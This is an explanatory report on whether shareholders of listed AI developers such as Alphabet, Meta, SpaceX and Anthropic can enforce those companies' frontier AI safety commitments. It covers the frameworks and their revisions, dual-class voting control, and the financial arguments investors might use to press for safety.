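# Can Shareholders Hold Listed Companies to Their AI Safety Commitments?

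## What have listed AI companies promised, and what would it take to enforce it?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety commitments, which are promises about how they will test those systems, when they will hold one back, and how they will protect them from theft. Most of these commitments began as voluntary statements. Governments helped set the terms of some, and the companies wrote the others themselves. Several of these companies are listed on a stock exchange, and their shareholders have legal powers that other critics lack. They can vote, propose resolutions, replace directors and sometimes sue. The extent of those powers depends on company law, who holds the votes, and exactly what each company promised.

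### Who decides what

Shareholders own a company but do not run it. They elect the directors, vote on mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document), and may propose resolutions for a shareholder vote. In the United States, such a resolution, called a shareholder proposal, is usually advisory, so the board may ignore it even if a majority votes for it.

The board of directors is legally responsible for managing the company. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large transactions and oversees risk. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, but US courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith and on adequate information. A board therefore has wide legal discretion to back an early release of an AI model.

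Managers make the daily decisions, including most decisions about AI safety. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves a model for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. A shareholder who objects to a release has to get the directors to overrule the managers.

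Shareholders vote at the annual meeting, where they elect directors, give an advisory vote on executive pay, confirm the auditor and decide on any proposals. Some weeks beforehand, the company sends out a proxy statement, which lists these items, and most investors vote in advance instead of attending. If a company meets each May and breaks a safety commitment in July, its shareholders will normally wait ten months for a vote.

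### Which AI developers have public shareholders

Four large AI developers have been listed for years: Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, listed in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, and that its founders and a trust keep the deciding votes. OpenAI remains private, and its offering has reportedly slipped to 2027.

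| Listed company | On the market since | Frontier safety framework | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2004 (as Google) | Frontier Safety Framework | version 3.1, April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 1986 | Frontier Governance Framework | first published February 2025 |
| Amazon | 1997 | Frontier Model Safety Framework | first published February 2025 |
| Meta | 2012 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | version 2, April 2026 |
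| SpaceX (xAI) | June 2026 | Risk Management Framework | first draft February 2025 |
| Anthropic | November 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | version 3.4, July 2026 |

Some of these companies also own large stakes in developers they do not control. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal, and Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia bought more in a private sale alongside the offering. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI after that company's restructuring in October 2025. Alphabet has owned part of SpaceX since 2015. An Amazon shareholder is therefore financially exposed to Anthropic's conduct but has no vote at Anthropic, and can only press Amazon to use whatever influence it has as an investor and supplier. Investors in the public markets have only this indirect route to influence OpenAI.

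### From the White House to company frameworks

The earliest joint promises date from July 2023, when seven companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI never did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what the signatories took on:

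- attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), with outside help
- share information about risks with governments and other companies
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it
- report publicly on capabilities, limits and safety tests
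- do research on risks to society
- apply AI to large social problems and help people adapt to it

The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the existing frontier. They were also worded loosely, with companies agreeing, for instance, to "empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to create 30 yes-or-no indicators to judge whether companies had complied. The researchers also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, and that only the item on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore keep or neglect the other seven without leaving any public evidence.

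In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, this time including xAI, signed a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a framework naming the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each could choose its own level, so the value of the commitments depends on what the companies then promised in their frameworks.

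*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by late 2025. The frameworks share a basic design. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, tests its models for it, and says what safeguards it will apply once a model has that capability.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls these thresholds "critical capability levels". They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that speeds up AI research. The company assesses each new frontier model against them before its first external release, except for small, low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model reaches a level, an internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before general release.

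Meta replaced its original framework on 8 April 2026. The new one sorts models into critical, high, and moderate or lower risk in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" with each major release, including test results and its reasons for releasing the model. But it heavily qualifies some duties. For example, it will tighten access to the weights of a critical-risk model only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

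Microsoft and Amazon published shorter frameworks in February 2025, both covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that can act or do research on their own. xAI set a more numerical standard in the August 2025 version of its framework, which said that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a particular honesty test. That standard is easy to check but very low.

### What enforcement needs

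For a shareholder, or anyone else, to hold a company to a safety commitment, four things have to be true:

1. The promise is specific enough that people can agree on what would break it.
2. Someone outside the management can see a breach.
3. Someone who sees it has the power to act.
4. Acting imposes a cost that the company would rather avoid.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, now in force, includes the promise "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." A Risk Report is the company's account of the dangers of its models and why it went ahead with them. Because the wording sets a deadline, anyone can check whether a report has appeared on time, although a punctual report can still lack detail.

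Google DeepMind, by contrast, will treat its safeguards as adequate if the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level", and the company decides what is acceptable. It may also count in a model's favour that rival models are as capable and have few safeguards, so its standard can fall if other companies lower theirs. An outsider who thinks that a release broke this promise would have to show that Google DeepMind did not believe the risk was acceptable when it said it did.

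The second kind of wording is more common where the stakes are highest. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Vague wording is defensible because nobody knows in detail what safeguards a model two generations away will need. But it means that shareholders can usually check promises about paperwork more easily than promises that would stop a dangerous release, where compliance tends to be a matter of opinion.

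Breaches are also hard for shareholders to detect, even when the promise is clear. Anthropic's policy has one of the fuller internal systems for catching them. Staff can report violations anonymously, the board hears about such reports every quarter, and an outside party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. But if Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a serious safety risk, it says it will notify the board and "may" notify the public, so shareholders could learn of it late or not at all.

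### Promises that a company can rewrite

All of this assumes that the promise stays the same, but a frontier safety framework is a company policy, and the company can change it without asking its shareholders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's trust. Google DeepMind says that it may change its approach and that it expects its framework to evolve substantially. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer, is responsible for updates.

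In a small example from 2024, Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this on its page of policy updates, judged the effect on safety minimal, and said the extra days had improved the tests. The explanation is reasonable, and few companies would have admitted the lapse at all, but Anthropic still responded to it by extending the interval to six months in the new version of the policy.

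The revision of 24 February 2026 was far larger. Until then, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. A model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example, would need at least enough security to stop a foreign state from stealing it.

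Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) split the policy into what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do and a more demanding set of recommendations for the whole industry. It moved security against state-level thieves to the recommendations, and Anthropic writes of these that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also added a public roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

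Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back regardless of what others do, but it did not give up every promise to stop. Under the new text, it keeps the safeguards already in place against chemical and biological misuse. It also commits to delay development in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

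People disagree about how firm that promise was. Anthropic says the earlier policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a footnote in the old policy that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A shareholder who relied on the headline promise and missed the footnote would have misjudged what the company owed.

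Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change (2026). Tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, government action on AI safety had moved slowly, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause, perhaps for years, or something close to one. Anthropic therefore changed its promise as keeping it was about to become very expensive, which is when an outsider would most want it to hold.

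The freedom to rewrite undermines each of the four conditions. A company can make a specific promise and then change it in the next version. Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research helps determine when an outside reviewer must examine its Risk Reports, and the company reworked that threshold in February, April and July 2026. In July it specified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools dramatically sped up research but other factors cancelled out the gain. Anthropic says the concept is hard to pin down, and it surely is, but an investor who had planned to watch for the old threshold now has to watch for a different one.

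Breaches also become harder to see, because conduct that would have broken the old text may comply with the new one. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic publishes such a log, with reasons for the changes and, for most revisions, a marked-up comparison. Google DeepMind lists its versions with brief notes. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter commentary, the April 2026 update was the company's first without a press release.

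If shareholders win a vote asking a company to follow its framework, the company can still change the framework afterward. When a promise becomes burdensome, amending it usually does the company less harm than breaking it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic lost some people's trust over the February revision, and they worry that other developers will use it as an excuse. Investors still bought the company's shares nine months after the revision at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78.

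There is a serious case for leaving companies this freedom. Karnofsky argues that a rigid commitment can force a company to spend effort on the wrong safeguards, or to meet the letter of a rule that no longer serves its purpose. Williams and Freund note that the old policy also gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a pause. They were critical of the revision at first but came to think that an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a stricter one it would not follow. Revisions can also add constraints, as in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

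These are good arguments for allowing a framework to be revised, but weaker ones for letting the company that made the promise revise it alone. A company could put a core commitment in its charter, which US directors generally cannot amend without a shareholder vote, or in a contract that the other party could enforce. The frameworks are neither charter provisions nor contracts. Even in California, where a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, the developer still writes the framework.

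## Who controls the votes at these companies?

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold most of the votes, so other shareholders cannot pass a resolution or elect a director against their wishes. Anthropic's founders and trust have similar control through a different arrangement. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, so a shareholder campaign at either company could in principle win.

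The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX get their power from dual-class share structures, in which some shares carry more votes than others. They keep the high-vote shares and sell low-vote ones to the public, which lets them raise money without giving up control.

### Alphabet's vote of June 2026

Alphabet has three classes of share. Class A shares trade on the stock exchange and carry one vote each. Class B shares do not trade, carry ten votes each and belong almost entirely to insiders. Class C shares trade but carry no vote, and Alphabet uses them to pay its staff.

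According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), there were about 836 million Class B shares in April 2026. With ten votes each, they made up 6.9% of all shares but carried 58.9% of all votes. The co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held 52.7% of the votes. BlackRock, the largest outside holder listed in the statement, held 2.5%.

At Alphabet's annual meeting on 5 June 2026, two investors asked the board to move to one vote per share, ideally within seven years. Alphabet published the result on 11 June in a Form 8-K, the notice US companies file after significant events. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of that filing, puts the total votes for, against and abstaining at about 12.37 billion. The proposal failed, with 31.1% of them in favour.

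Alphabet does not publish results by share class, so analysts have to estimate outside support, meaning support among everyone except the high-vote holders. The usual method assumes that every Class B share voted as the board recommended, which here meant against. It then subtracts those 8.36 billion votes from the "against" column and from the total:

| Votes on equal voting (millions, rounded) | As counted | Without Class B |
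|---|---|---|
| For | 3,847 | 3,847 |
| Against | 8,503 | 145 |
| Abstained | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 12,370 | 4,013 |
| Support | 31.1% | 95.9% |

On this estimate, about 96% of the outside vote favoured equal voting, but outside shareholders could not have passed the proposal on their own. If every outside vote cast had been in favour, support would have been 4.01 billion out of 12.37 billion, or about 32%. If every Class A share had been voted in favour, including those that were not voted at all, support would have reached 41%.

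The published percentage is a poor guide to what investors think, because it was already close to the maximum possible. It has also barely changed. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) lists 3.94 billion votes for and 8.87 billion against, or just under 31% in favor. The 2025 result was 30.6%.

### How far to trust the estimate

The published totals allow outside support of at most 96%. That figure assumes that the owners of all the Class B shares voted no. If some of them didn't vote or voted yes, outsiders cast more of the no votes and outside support was lower.

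Page and Brin hold about 7.48 billion of the 8.36 billion Class B votes, and they presumably opposed the proposal for equal voting. If none of the other Class B holders voted, support among outside shareholders was about 79%. If all of them voted in favour, it was about 74%.

The assumption about Class B votes matters more when the outside vote is close. Alphabet's executive pay programme won 80.75% approval as counted. Removing all Class B votes lowers approval to 40.7%, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that most outside voting power opposed the programme. But if only the founders' Class B shares were voted, approval among everyone else was about 51%. The same change would lower outside support for a proposal on AI training data from 38% to 31%. Such estimates can identify overwhelming support among outside shareholders, but they are too imprecise to show whether a narrow majority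 was for or against.

The method also covers only the shareholders who voted. Owners of about 1.8 billion Class A shares did not vote on the proposal, and Class C shares, which make up 45% of all Alphabet shares, carry no voting rights.

### Meta and SpaceX

Meta's structure is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, holds nearly all the high-vote Class B stock. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists him with 99.8% of those shares and 60.8% of all votes. BlackRock is next among the large holders, with 2.8%.

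The same equal-voting proposal got 26.5% of the vote at Meta in May 2026. The newsletter corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that support rises to 85.2% when Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes are removed. This estimate is safer than the one for Alphabet because it depends only on how Zuckerberg voted, and his board had recommended voting against the proposal. The proposal's backers put support among outside shareholders at 84% in 2024, in a statement reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and at 88% in 2025. Meta has not changed its share structure after three years of such results.

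Another 2026 proposal asked Meta to publish its vote results by share class, which would have replaced these estimates with actual figures. ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, published the case for the proposal, including the point that Meta had not identified any material burden in doing so. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were transparent enough. The proposal got 20.1% of the vote. Corpgov's adjusted figure is 64.7%, but Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors how to vote, describes the outside support as only near a majority in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The two may differ because only one counts shares that nobody voted.

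Votes are more concentrated at SpaceX than at either of these companies. Before SpaceX listed, Elon Musk had roughly 85% of the votes and about 94% of the ten-vote Class B shares, according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus of 3 June 2026 put his share of the votes at more than 82% after the offering, which leaves less than 18% for all other shareholders combined.

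Musk also has protection that Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders lack. At most companies the board can dismiss the chief executive, even if a founder could later replace the board. At SpaceX, only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called this provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Fortune (2026) reported that a group of fund overseers objected in a letter that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself. If xAI, now part of SpaceX, broke its safety framework, the directors could not dismiss Musk over it without his consent.

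### Microsoft and Amazon

At Microsoft and Amazon each share carries one vote, so published vote results need no adjustment for shares that carry extra votes. Microsoft's largest holders are Vanguard and BlackRock, which together hold roughly a sixth of the company. Both mainly run index funds, which buy every company in a stock index instead of choosing among them. Amazon's largest individual shareholder is its founder, Jeff Bezos, with a little under a tenth, but Vanguard and BlackRock together hold more.

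Millions of people put their savings in index funds, but the funds own the shares, and a small team at each fund manager normally casts all the votes. These teams usually support the directors a company nominates, and in recent years they have rarely supported proposals on social or environmental subjects. Vanguard's US funds backed none of about 400 such proposals in the 2024 season, and BlackRock backed about 4% in the year to June 2024.

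The Alphabet result suggests that index managers treat voting rights differently from other issues. If all the Class B votes went against equal voting, only about 165 million outside votes opposed it or abstained. BlackRock had last reported sole voting power over 321 million Alphabet shares, so it can hardly have voted them all against. Index managers will evidently oppose a founder-controlled board on shareholders' rights in general, but that doesn't mean they will oppose one over how it tests an AI model.

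Two changes are breaking up these large blocks of votes. Vanguard reorganised in January 2026, and its divisions now report their holdings separately, so Alphabet could no longer tell whether any one division held more than 5% of its Class A shares. Campaigners who once had to persuade one Vanguard team may now have to persuade more.

Fund managers have also begun to hand some votes to their clients. BlackRock started doing so for large institutions in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street, another big index manager, have similar programmes. Clients generally pick a policy from a short menu, such as voting with the board or following a proxy adviser's sustainability guidelines, rather than studying each proposal. The manager then applies that policy to their portion of the fund.

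Letting clients choose a voting policy is likely to have a modest effect on any one vote. Suppose a manager holds 8% of Microsoft and would vote all of it against a safety proposal. If clients with a quarter of that stake choose their own policy, and half of those shares are voted for the proposal, 1% of Microsoft's shares switch from against to for. Client choice could also work against safety campaigns, since a client can choose to follow the board on everything.

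No founder has a veto at these two companies, so the obstacle is persuading investors. The best-supported AI-related proposal at Amazon in 2026, on data centres and emissions, got 18.4% of the vote, according to Glass Lewis. To win a majority there, a campaign would have to persuade the index managers, but at Alphabet it could persuade all of them and still lose.

### Why equal-voting proposals fail

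Proposals to abolish dual-class shares fail because the people who hold the extra votes can vote them down. Even a majority vote would not change the share structure, since the proposals are advisory. Under Delaware law, which governs Alphabet, the board would first have to propose a change to the charter. Shareholders would then vote on it, and a class of shares that stood to lose powers would generally also vote separately. Page and Brin, who hold 89% of Class B, could block the change at either vote.

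Founders can also use their control to preserve it. The investors behind the Alphabet proposal point out that insiders' votes approved the creation of non-voting Class C shares despite other shareholders' opposition. Because Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, it can issue hundreds of millions of them without diluting the founders' votes.

If Alphabet or Meta put a safety commitment in its charter, the board and founders could normally remove it together. The commitment would bind them only if changing it also required someone else's consent, such as that of a majority of the outside shareholders.

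Alphabet's board argues that its voting structure protects the company from short-term pressure and lets managers make long-term investments, including in AI. This could help safety, because a founder who cannot lose a vote could delay a profitable model for a year despite investors' complaints. But the founder could also release the model early over their objections, so the effect on safety depends on the founder's judgement.

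### What a time limit would do

The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large US investors, recommends that companies with dual-class shares convert each high-vote share into an ordinary one seven years after listing. On that schedule, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in 2011 and Zuckerberg would have lost his in 2019.

| Company | Founders' share of votes in 2026 | With one vote per voting share |
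|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Page and Brin) | 52.7% | about 11% |
| Meta (Zuckerberg) | 60.8% | about 13% |
| SpaceX (Musk) | more than 82% | about 42% |

These figures leave out Alphabet's Class C shares, and the SpaceX estimate uses the 42% of the equity that the fund overseers attributed to Musk. At Alphabet and Meta, a time limit would turn a controlling founder into a large shareholder whom others could outvote. It might change little at SpaceX, because Musk's 42% would still be a majority of the votes cast whenever holders of fewer than 84% of the shares voted.

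Removing the founders' extra votes would not by itself create a majority for AI safety proposals. If Alphabet's Class B shares had carried one vote each in June 2026, and shareholders had voted as they did, the proposal for equal voting rights would have passed with about 79% of the vote. The proposal on AI training data, the most popular of the AI proposals, would have failed with about 31%.

The financial evidence on time limits for extra votes is mixed. CNA's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* cites a 2024 study in which, over five and ten years, US companies with several share classes outperformed those with one. It also cites a European Corporate Governance Institute paper, which found that investors at first pay a premium for dual-class companies, but that the shares trade at a discount roughly seven to nine years after listing. The second finding fits a seven-year limit well. Neither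 study measured whether founders with extra votes keep their promises.

Investors can get a time limit on a founder's extra votes much more easily before a company lists, when they can refuse to buy, than afterwards, when the founder has to agree. The limit also takes a long time to take effect. If SpaceX had accepted a seven-year limit when it listed, Musk would have kept his extra votes until 2033, years after the date by which Anthropic's leaders thought they might cross their higher danger thresholds.

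## Do investors have a reason to press for safety?

Investors have three possible reasons to press AI developers for safety. Unsafe products can cost the company money, harm caused by one company can hurt others they own, and some investors care about people as well as profit. The second reason applies best to large-scale AI risk, but BlackRock, the world's largest fund manager, does not vote its shares on that basis.

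### Unsafe products cost the company money

The simplest argument concerns financial materiality, which means that a risk is large enough to matter to a reasonable investor in the company. It has four premises:

1. An unsafe product exposes its maker to lawsuits, fines, forced redesigns and lost customers.
2. Those costs exceed the cost of preventing the harm.
3. Shareholders bear them through lower profits and a lower share price.
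4. Managers give them too little weight, perhaps because they expect to have left before the bill arrives.

Without the fourth premise, managers would take the precautions unprompted.

The best test of this argument at a listed AI developer comes from social media. *Shareholders Warned Meta's Board About Child Safety Seven Years Ago* (2026), a statement by As You Sow, which campaigned on the issue, dates the first shareholder proposals to 2019. These proposals raised children's mental health and images of child abuse on Facebook. As You Sow says it withdrew its own proposal after the company promised reforms in 2020, and that the reforms amounted to little.

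Investors then put child-safety proposals to a vote every year from 2021 to 2024, and Zuckerberg's votes defeated all of them. Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026), written to win votes for a later proposal, puts support among outside shareholders in those years at 54% to 59%.

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading users about safety, and a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Meta's shares fell 8% after the verdicts. A Delaware court ruled that month that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against such claims, because the claims arose from deliberate design choices. In May, Meta's shareholders rejected a request for a report on tying executives' pay to child safety.

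A group of states took Meta to trial on 18 August, and the company settled on 26 August. Meta (2026) put the payment at about $18 billion over ten years, including $5.3 billion that is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and pay matching amounts. Other totals are slightly lower, including the figure from court papers in Reuters' *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media case* (2026). Meta denied the allegations but agreed to a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and a block on overnight use. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta also accepted an independent auditor and a ban on misleading statements about its safety features.

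The campaigners were right that child safety would become expensive, but it is less clear that ignoring them was a bad financial decision. The full payment averages $1.8 billion a year, and Meta had just earned about $16 billion in one quarter. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, called the sum "hardly a body blow" in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta's shares slipped 0.4% in early trading, although investors had had months to prepare for bad news. Thousands of other lawsuits continue, so the final cost will be higher. To judge whether Meta lost money overall, an investor would also need to know how much it earned from the features it has now agreed to restrict.

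No one can say whether the proposals would have prevented the harm if they had passed. The later ones mostly asked for reports, targets and measurements. State officials used consumer-protection law to obtain the time limits and the auditor.

An AI chatbot that harmed its users over several years could lead to a similar case, with identifiable victims, internal research and existing laws that apply. AI developers have already paid large settlements over other issues. Anthropic, for example, paid authors $1.5 billion over copyright, a settlement that Fortune (2026) compared with Meta's.

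A catastrophe, by contrast, might come without years of smaller lawsuits as a warning, and the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so if a company is worth $1 trillion, a $5 trillion disaster costs its shareholders no more than a $1 trillion one. If the disaster left no working courts, the company would pay nothing. The financial argument is therefore weakest for the dangers that frontier safety frameworks were written to prevent.

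### Investors who own the whole market

Large pension funds and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company, so they lose money when one company damages the others. The argument from universal ownership starts from this exposure and adds that such a fund cannot escape the harm by selling. As Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026) explains, a fund that sells one badly run company has to buy more of the rest of the index, which the harm still affects. The argument also requires that preventing the harm costs less than the expected damage to the portfolio, and that the fund's pressure can change what the company does.

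Suppose an AI developer can adopt a safety measure that costs it $2 billion. The measure removes a 0.1% chance of an accident that would cost other companies $5 trillion and the developer nothing, so it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion.

| | Owns 1% of the developer only | Owns 1% of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the measure's cost | –$20 million | –$20 million |
| Share of the expected loss avoided | $0 | +$50 million |
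| Net effect | –$20 million | +$30 million |

An investor who cares only about money should oppose the measure in the first case and support it in the second. In general, the measure is profitable for anyone whose percentage stake in the other companies is more than 40% of their percentage stake in the developer. An index fund easily meets this condition. A founder who owns 13% of the developer, roughly Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, would need to own more than 5.2% of every other company. So the people with the most votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have the least reason to accept this argument.

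The result also depends on the chance of an accident. The whole-market investor breaks even if that chance is 0.04%. If it is 0.01%, the measure prevents an expected loss of only $500 million, which is less than it costs. Nobody has the data to tell 0.1% from 0.01% for a kind of accident that has never happened. Market prices offer little help, because insurance against the collapse of the financial system is worthless if the insurer collapses too. Even this broader calculation caps the investor's loss at the value of the portfolio and counts deaths only as far as they reduce profits.

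### If a rival goes ahead anyway

A safety measure at one developer may achieve little if another developer takes the same risk. In the example, if there is a 60% chance that a rival would cause the accident anyway, the expected benefit falls from $5 billion to $2 billion, and the whole-market investor no longer gains. Meta raised the same problem about its settlement, saying that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. The agreement partly addresses this by making Meta's limits stricter if its competitors join.

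Universal owners have a partial answer too, because they hold shares in several competing developers and can ask each for the same measure. But they have no vote at OpenAI and very little influence at SpaceX. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owned 0.05% of SpaceX in June 2026 but held 0.01% of the votes, according to Universal Asset Owners.

The $2 billion cost estimate could also be far too low. If a delay let a competitor take the lead, the developer might lose much more, and some hedge funds are already pressing companies to adopt AI faster. An investor that owns the whole market recovers part of that loss when customers move to another company it owns, but it would not if the whole industry slowed down. Ten companies make up about 40% of the S&P 500, according to a figure Proxy Impact cites, and several of them depend heavily on AI growth. Universal ownership is therefore a better argument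 for cheap precautions that every developer adopts than for a long pause.

### Why index managers may not press

Index-fund managers cast their clients' votes but gain very little from a safer market. Suppose a manager's funds own 8% of every company and charge 0.05% a year. If the manager secured the measure in the example, its clients would gain an expected $240 million, but its fees would rise by only about $120,000 a year. Competing managers' clients would benefit just as much, even if those managers had spent nothing.

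Managers therefore employ few people for this work. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) describes a team of more than 60 people that voted at over 12,000 companies in a year, or about 200 per person. Vanguard voted at 13,432 companies in 2025 and held discussions with 1,336 of them, according to its *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report*. These teams can concentrate on the largest companies, and the ones BlackRock met account for about 70% of the value of its clients' shares. But few such teams are likely to include someone who can judge whether a developer tested a model properly.

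Large managers also face political and legal limits. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, tightened its guidance on how hard a big shareholder can press a company and still disclose its stake on a simpler form. *BlackRock’s 2026 Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026) reports that BlackRock now states that it complies with the guidance and does not try to influence control of any company. Vanguard reorganised in January partly in response to concerns about its concentrated voting power, according to Georgeson's *Vanguard 2026 Policy update* (2026).

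Investors who press a whole industry to slow down risk being sued. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce production. A joint campaign to delay AI models could attract a similar accusation. BlackRock says it does not act collectively with other shareholders when it votes, which rules out the kind of campaign that would best address the problem of rivals.

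### Shareholders may want more than money

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made a different argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They were responding to Milton Friedman, who held that a company should make as much money as it legally can and leave its shareholders to spend the proceeds on good causes. This works if shareholders can repair the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it, but Hart and Zingales pointed out that shareholders often can't. In those cases, they concluded, managers should follow what shareholders want overall, including their ethical wishes, and should let them vote on what that is.

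Shareholders cannot undo some harms from AI. For example, once someone has stolen or published a model's weights, shareholders cannot use their dividends to get them back.

This argument can change the mind of the investor in the earlier example who owned shares only in the developer. If the developer is worth $2 trillion, the $2 billion measure costs someone with $10,000 of the developer's shares about $10. Many people would give up $10 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster, even if the disaster would not reduce their savings.

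The argument's weak premise is that whoever votes the shares will act on such wishes. Under its standard voting policy, BlackRock considers only clients' long-term financial interests, and US law holds the trustees of private pension plans to a similar standard. Clients could express other wishes by choosing their own voting policy, but most have not. In mid-2026, BlackRock offered that choice for $3.96 trillion of index-fund shares, and clients had used it for $923 billion.

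Investors' motives are also hard to infer from their purchases. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions against shareholders' financial interests, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Investors still paid more than the advertised price range. Some may have approved of the trade-off, while others probably just expected the shares to rise.

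### What large investors do

BlackRock asks whether a shareholder proposal addresses a material risk to the company's long-term financial performance. This test applies the first of the three arguments to one company at a time, so it leaves out the damage to the rest of the portfolio. BlackRock supported about 9% of the shareholder proposals it voted on in the year to June 2026, most often those on shareholders' rights. Its policy could still apply to some AI safety concerns. According to Cooley's *Key Updates in BlackRock’s and Vanguard’s 2026 US Proxy Voting Guidelines* (2026), BlackRock may object to how a board oversees material risks related to groups such as employees and consumers.

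Vanguard lists board oversight of strategy and risk among its four main concerns, but it is even less willing to back social proposals. It supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies in 2025, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026). State Street's policy has focused on board oversight, disclosure and shareholders' rights. All three could treat a broken safety commitment as a failure of oversight, but only if they thought it threatened the company's value.

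Norway's fund has gone further. Its manager, Norges Bank Investment Management, owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares in 2024, according to Reuters' *Companies need more AI competency at board level, Norway’s wealth fund says* (2024). In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, the manager's chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, hold boards accountable for how companies develop AI. They want extra controls on systems that could do severe harm, and independent checks of AI systems and of how companies manage the risks. They also say that a diversified, long-term investor would benefit from comprehensive AI regulation, which is close to the universal-ownership argument.

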